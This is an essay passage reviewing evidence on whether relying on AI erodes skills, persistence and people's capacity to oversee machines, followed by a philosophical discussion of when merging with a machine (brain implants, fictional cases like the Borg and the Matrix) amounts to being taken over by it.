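In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI systems that mark possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having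 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the people whose adenomas they would have found before, possibly because they had stopped searching the whole screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking growths for them.

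But the patients in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain. Zhou also notes that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

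| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI had changed significantly. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but the trial is weak evidence for it. The experienced Norwegians didn't find more polyps with AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The margin of error also allows for a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

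In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis that doesn't include the Norwegian trial, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. That seems right, because although a loss of skill within three months would be striking in such experienced doctors, so far one observational study suggests that it happens and one small trial suggests that it doesn't, or that the doctors recover.

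### Learners who get the answers

Learning is easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign students to use AI and then give everyone the same test. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues split nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version of the same model that gave hints instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

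Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam, according to Fan's (2026) evidence review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Those with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam. Both groups overestimated their progress. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that users of the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and users of the hint-giving version thought they had done much better.

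Adults who already work in a field can also learn less about a new tool when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, Tamkin's employer. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

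The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably how they learned. But with only 26 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) or more. Small trials that do find an effect often overestimate it.

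How the programmers used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores a lot. Four who only pasted in its code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway.

AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. The students then took supervised tests without AI, immediately afterward and a week later. Access to AI raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and the gain lasted the week. In an earlier draft, Contractor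 and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. Fan adds that the gains went mostly to students who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

The table compares these trials with three others that Fan reviews.

| What people were learning | Help from the AI | People in the trial | Later result without AI |
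|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Answers on request | About 1,000, including the group below | 17% lower |
| School mathematics | Hints | Same trial | No detectable difference |
| A programming library | Anything they asked for | 52 | 17 percentage points lower |
| University coursework | Anything they asked for | 120 | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| The subject of an essay | Anything they asked for | 117 | No detectable difference |
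| An unfamiliar topic | Anything they asked for | 211 | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Empathetic conversation | Feedback on their own attempts | 968 | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

The results are mostly consistent with the explanation that people learn by doing the difficult part of a task, and that AI does harm when it does that part for them. But Fan points out that nobody has tested this directly. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of assistant, but not to different ways of using one, and a student can use a hint-giving tutor lazily or an ordinary chatbot well. Making people do everything themselves also doesn't always work. In another trial, with 329 students, those who received only questions to prompt reflection revised their work less often than those who also received direct advice.

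AI may also help colonoscopy trainees build their skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that using AI in early training was associated with better colonoscopies later, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an October 2026 review of five trials, says the priority for research is how using AI affects doctors' later work without it.

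Outside experiments, students usually decide for themselves how to use AI, and the results look worse. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a June 2026 working paper that tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. AI use raised their homework scores by 18% and cut their time on assignments by about a third, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from the same month, examined 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that were easy to hand to a chatbot. Their unsupervised scores rose, but they later remembered less in supervised tests. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that the changes grew steadily for nearly three years and disappeared when students were supervised.

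That detail makes a general decline in schooling an unlikely explanation, because a decline would also affect supervised work and other kinds of problems. But these students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and such studies can't fully separate the effect of using AI from differences between the students who use it and those who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Some of those who asked may have done so because they were finding the puzzles hard.

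### People who stop trying

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring motivation. Participants worked on fraction problems, half of them with a chatbot that already had the answers. After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

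The final analysis of the first experiment included 305 people. Those who had used AI skipped 20% of the last three problems and solved 57%, while the others skipped 11% and solved 74%. Even if the AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up would explain only 9 points of the 17-point gap in problems solved. The rest presumably came from having had less practice.

However, the way Liu and colleagues excluded weak participants may have exaggerated the difference, because people who couldn't do fractions could stay in the AI group by copying answers. They corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people. The AI group still solved fewer problems, 71% against 77%, but it skipped only slightly more, 10% against 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The skip rate was 13% among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They had done about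 as well as everyone else on an initial test, but because they chose to use the AI that way, they may have differed from the others in ways the test didn't measure.

In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also performed worse and gave up more often after using AI. But skipping a fraction problem at the end of a 15-minute online job is weak evidence of whether someone would stop wanting to run their own life. Some participants may just have been annoyed at losing the AI's help.

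Other well-known studies measured effort rather than ability or motivation. In a 2025 study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing short essays. Some used ChatGPT, some used a search engine and some used neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of them couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Less brain activity is expected while a machine does the writing, so this result is weak evidence of declining skills, though Zhou cites it as a sign that they may decline. To test for a lasting effect, the researchers had nine of the ChatGPT users write without it in a final session. Their brain connections were still weaker than the comparison group's, but nine people is a small sample, and the comparison group had spent three sessions practising without help.

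Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people in 2025 who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey can't show whether people's confidence or their thinking habits came first, and it relied on their own accounts of how hard they had thought. Checking a reliable assistant less often may be sensible, just as it is sensible not to check every sum from a pocket calculator.

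Shen and Tamkin accidentally found a more direct sign of reluctance to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. But they were being paid to finish a dull task, so they may only have wanted to finish sooner. Some Claude users hand over far more personal decisions, but nobody has measured whether they used to make such decisions themselves.

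A good test of motivation would let people keep using AI. Researchers could ask people how much money they would give up to do tasks such as planning a holiday or writing to a friend themselves. They could then give a random half of them a capable assistant for a year and ask everyone again. If the amount fell sharply in that half but their ability didn't, the assistant would have weakened their motivation but not their skill.

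### What training restored in pilots

Airlines have much longer experience of skilled people supervising machines. Autopilots fly most of a typical airline flight, so pilots get little practice at flying by hand. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' manual flying skills had declined surprisingly little. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

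Losing skills through reliance on automation can be deadly. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, the crew didn't recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died. Regulators in Europe and the United States have since required airline pilots to practise recovering from this kind of stall in simulators.

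Training can restore much of a lost skill. Airline pilots in the United States must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Those who haven't can requalify by making three under supervision, usually in a simulator. When the pandemic grounded thousands of pilots in 2020, many for a year or more, airlines brought them back with refresher courses. The kind of training also matters. Annemarie Landman and colleagues found in 2018 that pilots who had trained with varied, unpredictable problems coped better with a surprise than pilots who had known what to expect in training.

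But aviation is close to a best case for restoring lost skills. The pilots had all learned to fly before they came to rely on the autopilot. Instructors and simulators were available, the law required the training, and passengers were willing to pay for it because plane crashes are so visible. A refresher course can't restore a skill someone never learned, and few offices have anything like a simulator.

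### From lost skills to lost control

Many people could lose skills without society losing control of its machines. Hardly anyone in a rich country can now shoe a horse, but this gives nobody power over the people who can't. Enfeeblement could make a society lose control of AI only if the loss of skills was widespread, affected the skills people need to oversee machines, and was hard to reverse.

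The evidence that the effect is widespread is suggestive at best. Fan reports that about one in eight conversations on a major AI platform involve coursework, and that in nearly half of a large sample of student conversations, the student gave an instruction and accepted the result with little discussion. The Chinese study covers many students, but Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. Companies can observe millions of people using AI but don't test what those people can do without it, while experiments that test this have rarely involved more than about a thousand people.

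Fan proposes a study linking students' use of AI in ordinary coursework, observed with their consent, to their results on tests taken without it. Students would be tested both immediately and after a delay, and the tests would include new kinds of problem. In part of the study, researchers would randomly vary whether the AI gave answers, hints or feedback. Fan expects effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, much smaller than in most of the trials so far. Even a simple trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. That is a large study, but school systems test far more students every year.

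The evidence about oversight is more direct. The programmers who used AI did worst at finding errors, which is what someone checking an AI system's code has to do. Doctors have a similar problem even when they haven't lost any skill. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently didn't know when to trust the model. In another trial, doctors trained in how AI works still followed its wrong advice.

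A society doesn't need everyone to be able to check a machine's work, and it can select the people who will do the checking. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined 10,419 competitive programmers between 2018 and 2025. Signs of relying on AI during practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Exams without AI may therefore select people who have used it to learn rather than to avoid learning. This is encouraging for jobs such as running a reactor, but less so for voters, jurors and local councillors, who also oversee institutions and don't have to pass an exam.

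Regular tests could show whether overseers were getting worse at catching AI errors. An employer or regulator could plant errors in an AI system's output and record how many the staff caught without other AI tools. Whoever ran the tests would need to keep them equally difficult from year to year and compare new recruits with people who had learned the job before AI. A steady decline in the recruits' scores would be a much better warning than a fall in homework effort.

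The argument for enfeeblement depends most on the claim that the loss would be hard to reverse, which is also the claim with the least evidence. Krook calls the decline of human autonomy irrevocable, but the longest follow-ups in the trials above lasted weeks or months. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that earlier aids such as writing and arithmetic mostly reorganised people's thinking without weakening it. They think AI is different because it also weighs evidence and recommends what to do, and they warn that regaining independent judgement could become too difficult. AI does differ in this way, but nobody has measured how difficult regaining that judgement would be.

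A simple example shows how a loss of skill could become permanent. Suppose a country has 10,000 people who can run its power grid by hand, spread evenly over 30-year careers, and it stops training new ones. After 20 years, about 3,300 are left. If each can train two newcomers over five years, the country can be back to 10,000 in ten years. But if it waits more than 25 years, everyone left will retire before they can finish training a successor. The country could still hire foreign operators, ask retired ones to come back or learn from manuals. An AI tutor that gave good hints might speed up the training, but the country would then be relying on AI to regain the skill, which would work only if the tutor did its job properly.

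The Norwegian trial is a small version of the test that would settle this. Researchers could follow professionals who had used AI for several years, take it away from a random half for a few months, and measure how long they took to return to their old standard. People who had learned the job with AI from the start would go through the same trial, with the same amount of retraining. If both groups recovered within weeks, a government that noticed a problem would have time to fix it. If only the experienced professionals recovered, the government would have to fix the problem before they retired.

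## When joining a machine differs from being taken over by one

A driver who can't find the way without a phone has joined with a machine in a modest sense, and so has a Parkinson's patient whose tremor stops when a stimulator is on. Few people would say a machine had taken over either of them. A machine has plainly taken over a Borg drone, although both the drone and the patient have hardware in their heads.

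Four questions distinguish joining a machine from being taken over by one better than the amount of hardware does. Who sets the goals that the person's actions serve? Did the person agree, and could they judge what they were agreeing to? Can anyone undo the arrangement? Is the same person still there afterwards?

Three questions help distinguish joining a machine from being taken over by it: whether the person agreed, whether they can undo it, and whether they keep their own goals. A "no" to one of them isn't enough to make it a takeover. An amputation can't be undone, for example, but the patient agrees to it and keeps their own goals. The question about goals probably matters most, because a machine that sets a person's goals can also make them agree.

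| Case | Who sets the goals? | Agreed, and able to judge? | Can anyone undo it? | Same person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg drone | The collective | No | Sometimes | Disputed |
| Prisoner of the Matrix | The prisoner, within limits set by the machines | No | For some prisoners | Yes |
| User of a brain implant | Nearly always the user | Usually | Mostly | Usually, but some patients or relatives say no |
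| Uploaded mind | The mind or whoever runs the computer | To the scan, but not to every later use | Not if the scan destroyed the brain | Disputed |
| Citizen in "The Machine Stops" | Nobody in particular | No | For very few | Yes |
| Heavy user of an AI assistant | The user, with some influence from the company | Yes, but without knowing the long-term effects | Probably | Yes |

Picard's crew get him back from the Borg, so becoming a drone isn't always permanent. He later breaks down because he couldn't stop what the Borg used him to do, which suggests that his own mind was still present and the collective overrode it. A drone taken in early childhood is a harder case because there may be no earlier adult self to recover.

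The prisoners of the Matrix choose careers and fall in love, mostly without interference. They also have real company, since most of the people they meet are other prisoners. Joe Carlsmith's essay *contact with reality* distinguishes being in a simulation from being alone in one. But the machines still decide what the prisoners are for, just as a farmer decides what a cow is for even though the cow chooses which grass to eat. The rebels avoid freeing people above a certain age because older minds have trouble letting go of the simulation.

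People can easily confuse how forcefully a device acts on the body with whose goal it serves. Mueller and colleagues describe a range from prompts that leave the decision to the wearer to movements that the wearer can't resist at the time. A patient in a powerful exoskeleton may be unable to resist a step, but she wanted to cross the room. Even a gentle prompt can serve someone else's goal, as advertisements do.

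An uploaded mind keeps its own goals only as long as whoever runs the computer doesn't change them, and the arguments about copies and gradual replacement don't settle whether it is the same person as the original. In "The Machine Stops", no ruler chose the goals, but Kuno is still under control because his objections change nothing. His mother would say that she agrees with the arrangement, though she has never known another. A heavy user of an assistant can close the account in a minute, but nobody has measured how long it would take to relearn the tasks the assistant had been doing.

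### Cypher and the experience machine

Cypher, a member of a crew that frees people from the Matrix, regrets being freed himself. Over dinner in the simulation, he tells an Agent that he knows his steak isn't real but enjoys it anyway. He offers to betray his captain if the machines will put him back in the simulation as someone rich and important, with no memory of the real world.

This bargain is wrong because it gets several of his friends killed, whatever he is entitled to do with his own life. He is better placed than almost any other prisoner to consent for himself, because he has lived both ways. But he also asks to forget, and after that he can't compare the two lives or ask to leave. If the machines made him poor instead of rich, he would never know that they had broken the deal.

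The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a similar choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that would stimulate a person's brain so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. They would choose the experiences in advance and, once inside, believe they were real. Nozick thought people would have good reasons to refuse. They want to do things as well as feel that they have done them, and they want to be a certain kind of person, which he thought someone floating in a tank could hardly be. He concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

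Most people say no when researchers ask whether they would plug into an experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites a 2014 study by Dan Weijers in which 84% of participants were against plugging in, and a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in which 71% were.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. The share was 13% among those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If the three groups were equal, each had 24 students, and the difference between 54% and 50% was one student.

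De Brigard argues that people prefer whatever life they are used to, real or not. This would explain why people refuse to enter the machine in Nozick's version, where reality is the familiar option. But Rowland points out that familiarity could also bias answers to the reversed version, where the machine is the familiar option. Leaving would also mean losing every friend and relative the students had known, which is a good reason to stay and not merely a bias. Weijers tried to remove both problems by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. People split roughly evenly over which life he should choose.

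In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still doubts that the thought experiment shows people value reality itself. He also discusses virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. These users know they are in a simulation and can log off, so what they do is much closer to a hobby than to being confined in a pod.

These experiments make popular approval weak evidence in either direction. If people mostly favour the life they have, then neither a prisoner's wish to stay in the Matrix nor a free person's horror of it shows whether captivity is good or bad for the prisoner. A vote on merging would have the same problem, because people would probably vote to keep living as they had grown up, with or without implants.

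### Approval that comes after the change

Cypher arranges to be made content, but the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" impose contentment on the inventor Sledge by operating on him. Afterward he is cheerful and sure that they have helped him, and he would gladly have consented if they had asked the next morning.

Later approval can be evidence that a change was good. Children don't consent to learning to read, but most are glad of it as adults. Someone whose severe depression lifts may be grateful for a treatment they could barely bring themselves to accept. But approval is evidence only if a bad change would probably have led to disapproval. The humanoids' surgery would have left Sledge just as happy if it had taken away everything he valued, so his happiness isn't evidence of whether it did.

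The *Star Trek: Voyager* episode "The Gift" (1997) presents the reverse case. Captain Janeway has cut a drone called Seven of Nine off from the Borg, who took her as a small child. Seven demands to go back. Janeway refuses because she thinks the Borg have left Seven unable to choose rationally, and Seven answers that Janeway is denying her a choice just as the Borg did. Seven later comes to value her life as an individual, but by then Janeway has changed her too. Her later approval can't by itself justify Janeway's decision unless a drone's approval would also justify what the Borg did.

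Doctors who use deep brain stimulation can switch the device off and ask the patient again, which the humanoids could not do. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues in the Netherlands described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move well but made him manic, and he had run up serious debts. Without stimulation he was calm but bedridden. His doctors judged him competent in that state, so they asked him then whether he wanted the device on. He chose to have it on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

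They had good reason to trust the man's choice when he was calm over his choice when he was manic, because when calm he could weigh the consequences of both options. His calm state was no more natural, since he was seriously ill. This reason wouldn't help if a device changed only what people cared about and left them able to reason, because each version of a person might then competently choose to go on existing.

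Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, explain how consent to stimulation differs from consent to surgery or drugs. A surgeon who destroys tissue needs consent only once, beforehand. A drug wears off, so patients often decide whether to take the next dose when its effects are weak. Stimulation is usually continuous, and stopping it takes a deliberate act, so patients normally judge the treatment while it is influencing them.

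Another approach is to look at a person's values over a longer period instead of comparing two moments. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) defends such an account, which also separates the authenticity of someone's traits from that of their values. This account gives a sensible answer about Sledge, who dropped a lifelong conviction overnight. It would be less help with a machine that changed someone's values gradually over twenty years, because the change could look very much like the effect of growing older.

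### What patients with brain stimulation report

Brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders is meant to change how people think and feel. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* cites the view that the treatment has failed if the patient's personality stays the same. But patients may find they have changed in ways they didn't want.

For *Becoming more oneself* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Amsterdam who were receiving brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Thirteen felt more like themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less like herself. Some of the 13 also had experiences that seemed alien, for example in their sex drive or assertiveness. One woman said that "the compulsions used to rule my life" and that she was now somewhat in charge again. In her case, the machine seems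 to have weakened the compulsions' control over her without taking control itself.

A man de Haan and colleagues call Adrian lost about 95% of his compulsions. Within minutes of the device being switched on, someone in the room told him he had completely changed, but he hadn't noticed. He became more open and sociable, and switched from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. Adrian believes he is now the man he would have been if he hadn't fallen ill at 13. His wife feels that "This is not the man I married", though she is glad he suffers less.

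Both could be right. He had been ill since childhood when she married him, so she never met the man he thinks he has recovered. He can't remember being that man as an adult either. Part of his evidence is that he now does things his father used to do, which is a reasonable clue but not a strong one.

Parkinson's patients usually want to move better, not to become someone else. For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 patients in Australia. Eight reported feeling estranged from themselves at times after surgery, and all eight had felt that the disease had taken over their lives. Four patients had not felt that the disease had taken over, and none of them reported estrangement. The other five accounts were unclear. With so few patients, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in twenty.

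In what Gilbert and colleagues call restorative estrangement, the more common kind, patients regained abilities but misjudged them. One woman felt so strong that she tried to move a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back. In deteriorative estrangement, patients lost control. Another woman became manic and impulsive and attempted suicide, and her children said they didn't recognise her.

A third woman set off on foot to reach her husband, a journey that would have taken days. She felt that she wasn't herself and couldn't stop it, but she knew that her doctors had turned the device up that day. "I knew what it was, so I knew it was fixable," she said, unlike with drugs, whose effects she said creep up on people. She was protected because the change was sudden and she knew its cause. If a device adjusted itself slightly every day, its user would have no sudden change to notice and no known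 event to blame.

Relatives notice some things that patients miss. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 Parkinson's patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, how the patient had changed. Most in both groups thought the patient had become less outgoing and more anxious. But eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while several relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable (seven in the paper's results section, four in its abstract). A relative's opinion isn't decisive either, because a patient who has become more assertive may be harder to live with without being any less authentic.

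Sledge's case differs from all of these. Some patients with stimulators complain, a few bitterly, but it would be more worrying if nobody ever regretted the treatment. It evidently leaves people able to disapprove of it, which makes the other patients' approval more believable.

### How often stimulation changes people

Interviews can't show how common these changes are. De Haan and colleagues chose people for their varied experiences, sometimes because a therapist thought a patient had an unusual story. Frederic Gilbert, who led the Australian interviews, later argued with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen that ethicists had greatly exaggerated the problem. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles and concluded that personality change had become an "unchallenged narrative", according to an abstract published by the University of Zurich.

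Pugh and colleagues report that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies in that review gave significant evidence of a link, and that none had a control group. They agree that the changes are probably rare and that more evidence is needed, but they doubt that better trials could always establish the cause. Suppose a patient moves freely and feels like a different person only when the device is on. The current might have changed the person directly, or the change might come from suddenly being well after years of illness. To separate the two, researchers would need a group who had recovered just as much without stimulation, but doctors mostly offer stimulation to people for whom nothing else has worked.

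Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covers 77 publications, of which 65 were opinion pieces or literature reviews, ten were interview studies and only two had quantitative data. In a study by Arten and Hamdan (2025), *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, 23 Parkinson's patients with stimulators were less extraverted than 23 who took medication alone, but the groups didn't differ in the other four personality traits. The stimulator group had also been ill for about twice as long, and nobody had tested them before surgery. Parkinson's disease affects brain regions involved in emotion and judgement, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out, so it can change personality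 without any device.

*Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* calls such effects mild, temporary and manageable in most cases. That is probably the best current summary, though the evidence for it is thin. Pugh and colleagues think the more important question is how much a change matters when it happens, whatever caused it. This seems right for a patient deciding whether to keep a device. But the cause matters a lot for anyone judging whether a machine has taken a person over, because recovering from an illness is very different from having an electric current alter one's wishes.

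### Whether a machine can be part of a mind

All of this assumes that the person and the machine are separate. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's mind can extend beyond the skull. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

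Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but they wouldn't count every handy object. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the information in it himself and accepted it at the time, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that depending on an object, however closely, doesn't make it part of one's thinking.

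Clark and Chalmers argue that a process can belong to a person wherever it takes place, so long as it plays the right role. If they are right, a person who merges with a machine may gain a larger mind rather than fall under the machine's control. Their argument also challenges Kitamura's model of augmentation, which assumes that the brain must do any processing that determines whether consent is valid.

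The opposing worry, that a part people can't inspect or remove really controls them, is too broad as it stands. People can't inspect their own hippocampus or safely remove it, and nobody thinks it controls them. But the hippocampus has no owner with different aims, and no company updates it. Suppose a company supplied Otto's notebook and overnight replaced the museum's address with that of a gallery that had paid for visitors. Otto would walk to the gallery, sincerely believing it was the museum. He would meet every condition except the last, because he never accepted the new address.

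This makes the doubtful condition the most useful one for AI. A notebook holds what its owner wrote in it, but an assistant mostly produces things its user has never considered. Someone who accepts them all without checking has a convenient source of beliefs, but it is a stretch to say those beliefs were already theirs.

Gutoreva and colleagues nevertheless argue in their 2026 position paper that developers should treat AI as part of the self. They say AI already helps determine what people notice and which options they consider before they start to deliberate, an influence for which they borrow the term "System 0". They therefore think it is a mistake to see AI safety as restraining an outside system. They want people and AI to regulate each other, with people responsible for goals and moral judgement and AI for finding patterns in large amounts of information. They fear "cognitive surrender",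 in which people hand over their judgement without thinking about it. Such people feel that they understand, because an explanation is always available, but have lost the ability to check it.

The paper describes the problem well, but it acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework directly. Its remedies also fit poorly with its thesis that the AI product is part of the user's self. It recommends that AI systems show their sources, express uncertainty and offer a variety of views. These are sensible rules for a product that somebody else makes and can still change, and somebody other than the user would have to enforce them.

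People can feel at home with a device and still feel estranged from themselves. One Parkinson's patient in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. Gilbert and colleagues had expected patients who thought of the device as part of themselves to feel less estranged, but the interviews gave this idea little support. One man who spoke of charging "myself" up in the morning was among those who felt they had lost their true self.

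### What supporters and critics of merging disagree about

Supporters and critics of merging with machines mostly agree that people's own goals should prevail. Hardly anyone in either group wants to be a drone or objects to an implant that lets a paralysed man move a cursor. They disagree about whose goals would be left after a much closer merger. Altman hopes for a single team of humans and machines, and Musk expects the human part to supply the will. Critics think the will might come instead from the machine or the company that trains it.

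It would be hard for a person to tell from the inside whether the machine had adopted their goals or they had adopted the machine's, because in both cases their goals match and the person is satisfied. Some devices already work while the user can't observe them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention headbands, already on sale, that monitor brain activity during sleep and respond with sound. The stakes are low as long as the headbands only play sounds.

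Supporters can answer that people don't see how their own brains form wishes either, and that friends would notice if someone's character changed. Friends do help, as relatives of the Parkinson's patients did, because the same device isn't influencing them. But fewer people would be free of that influence if most of a society used one company's product. A written record of what someone wanted before the join would be a more lasting check. It would show that the person's wishes had changed, though not whether the machine caused the change or the person had an ordinary change of mind.

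A better safeguard would be a connection that wears off, as drugs do. It could switch itself off for a week every few months and come back on only if the person, while disconnected, asked for it again. This would work best for modest devices. After a very deep merge, the disconnected person might no longer understand what they had been doing while merged well enough to judge it. Someone who had merged to keep up with machines would also fall behind during every pause, so they would have the same reason to skip the pauses as they had to merge.
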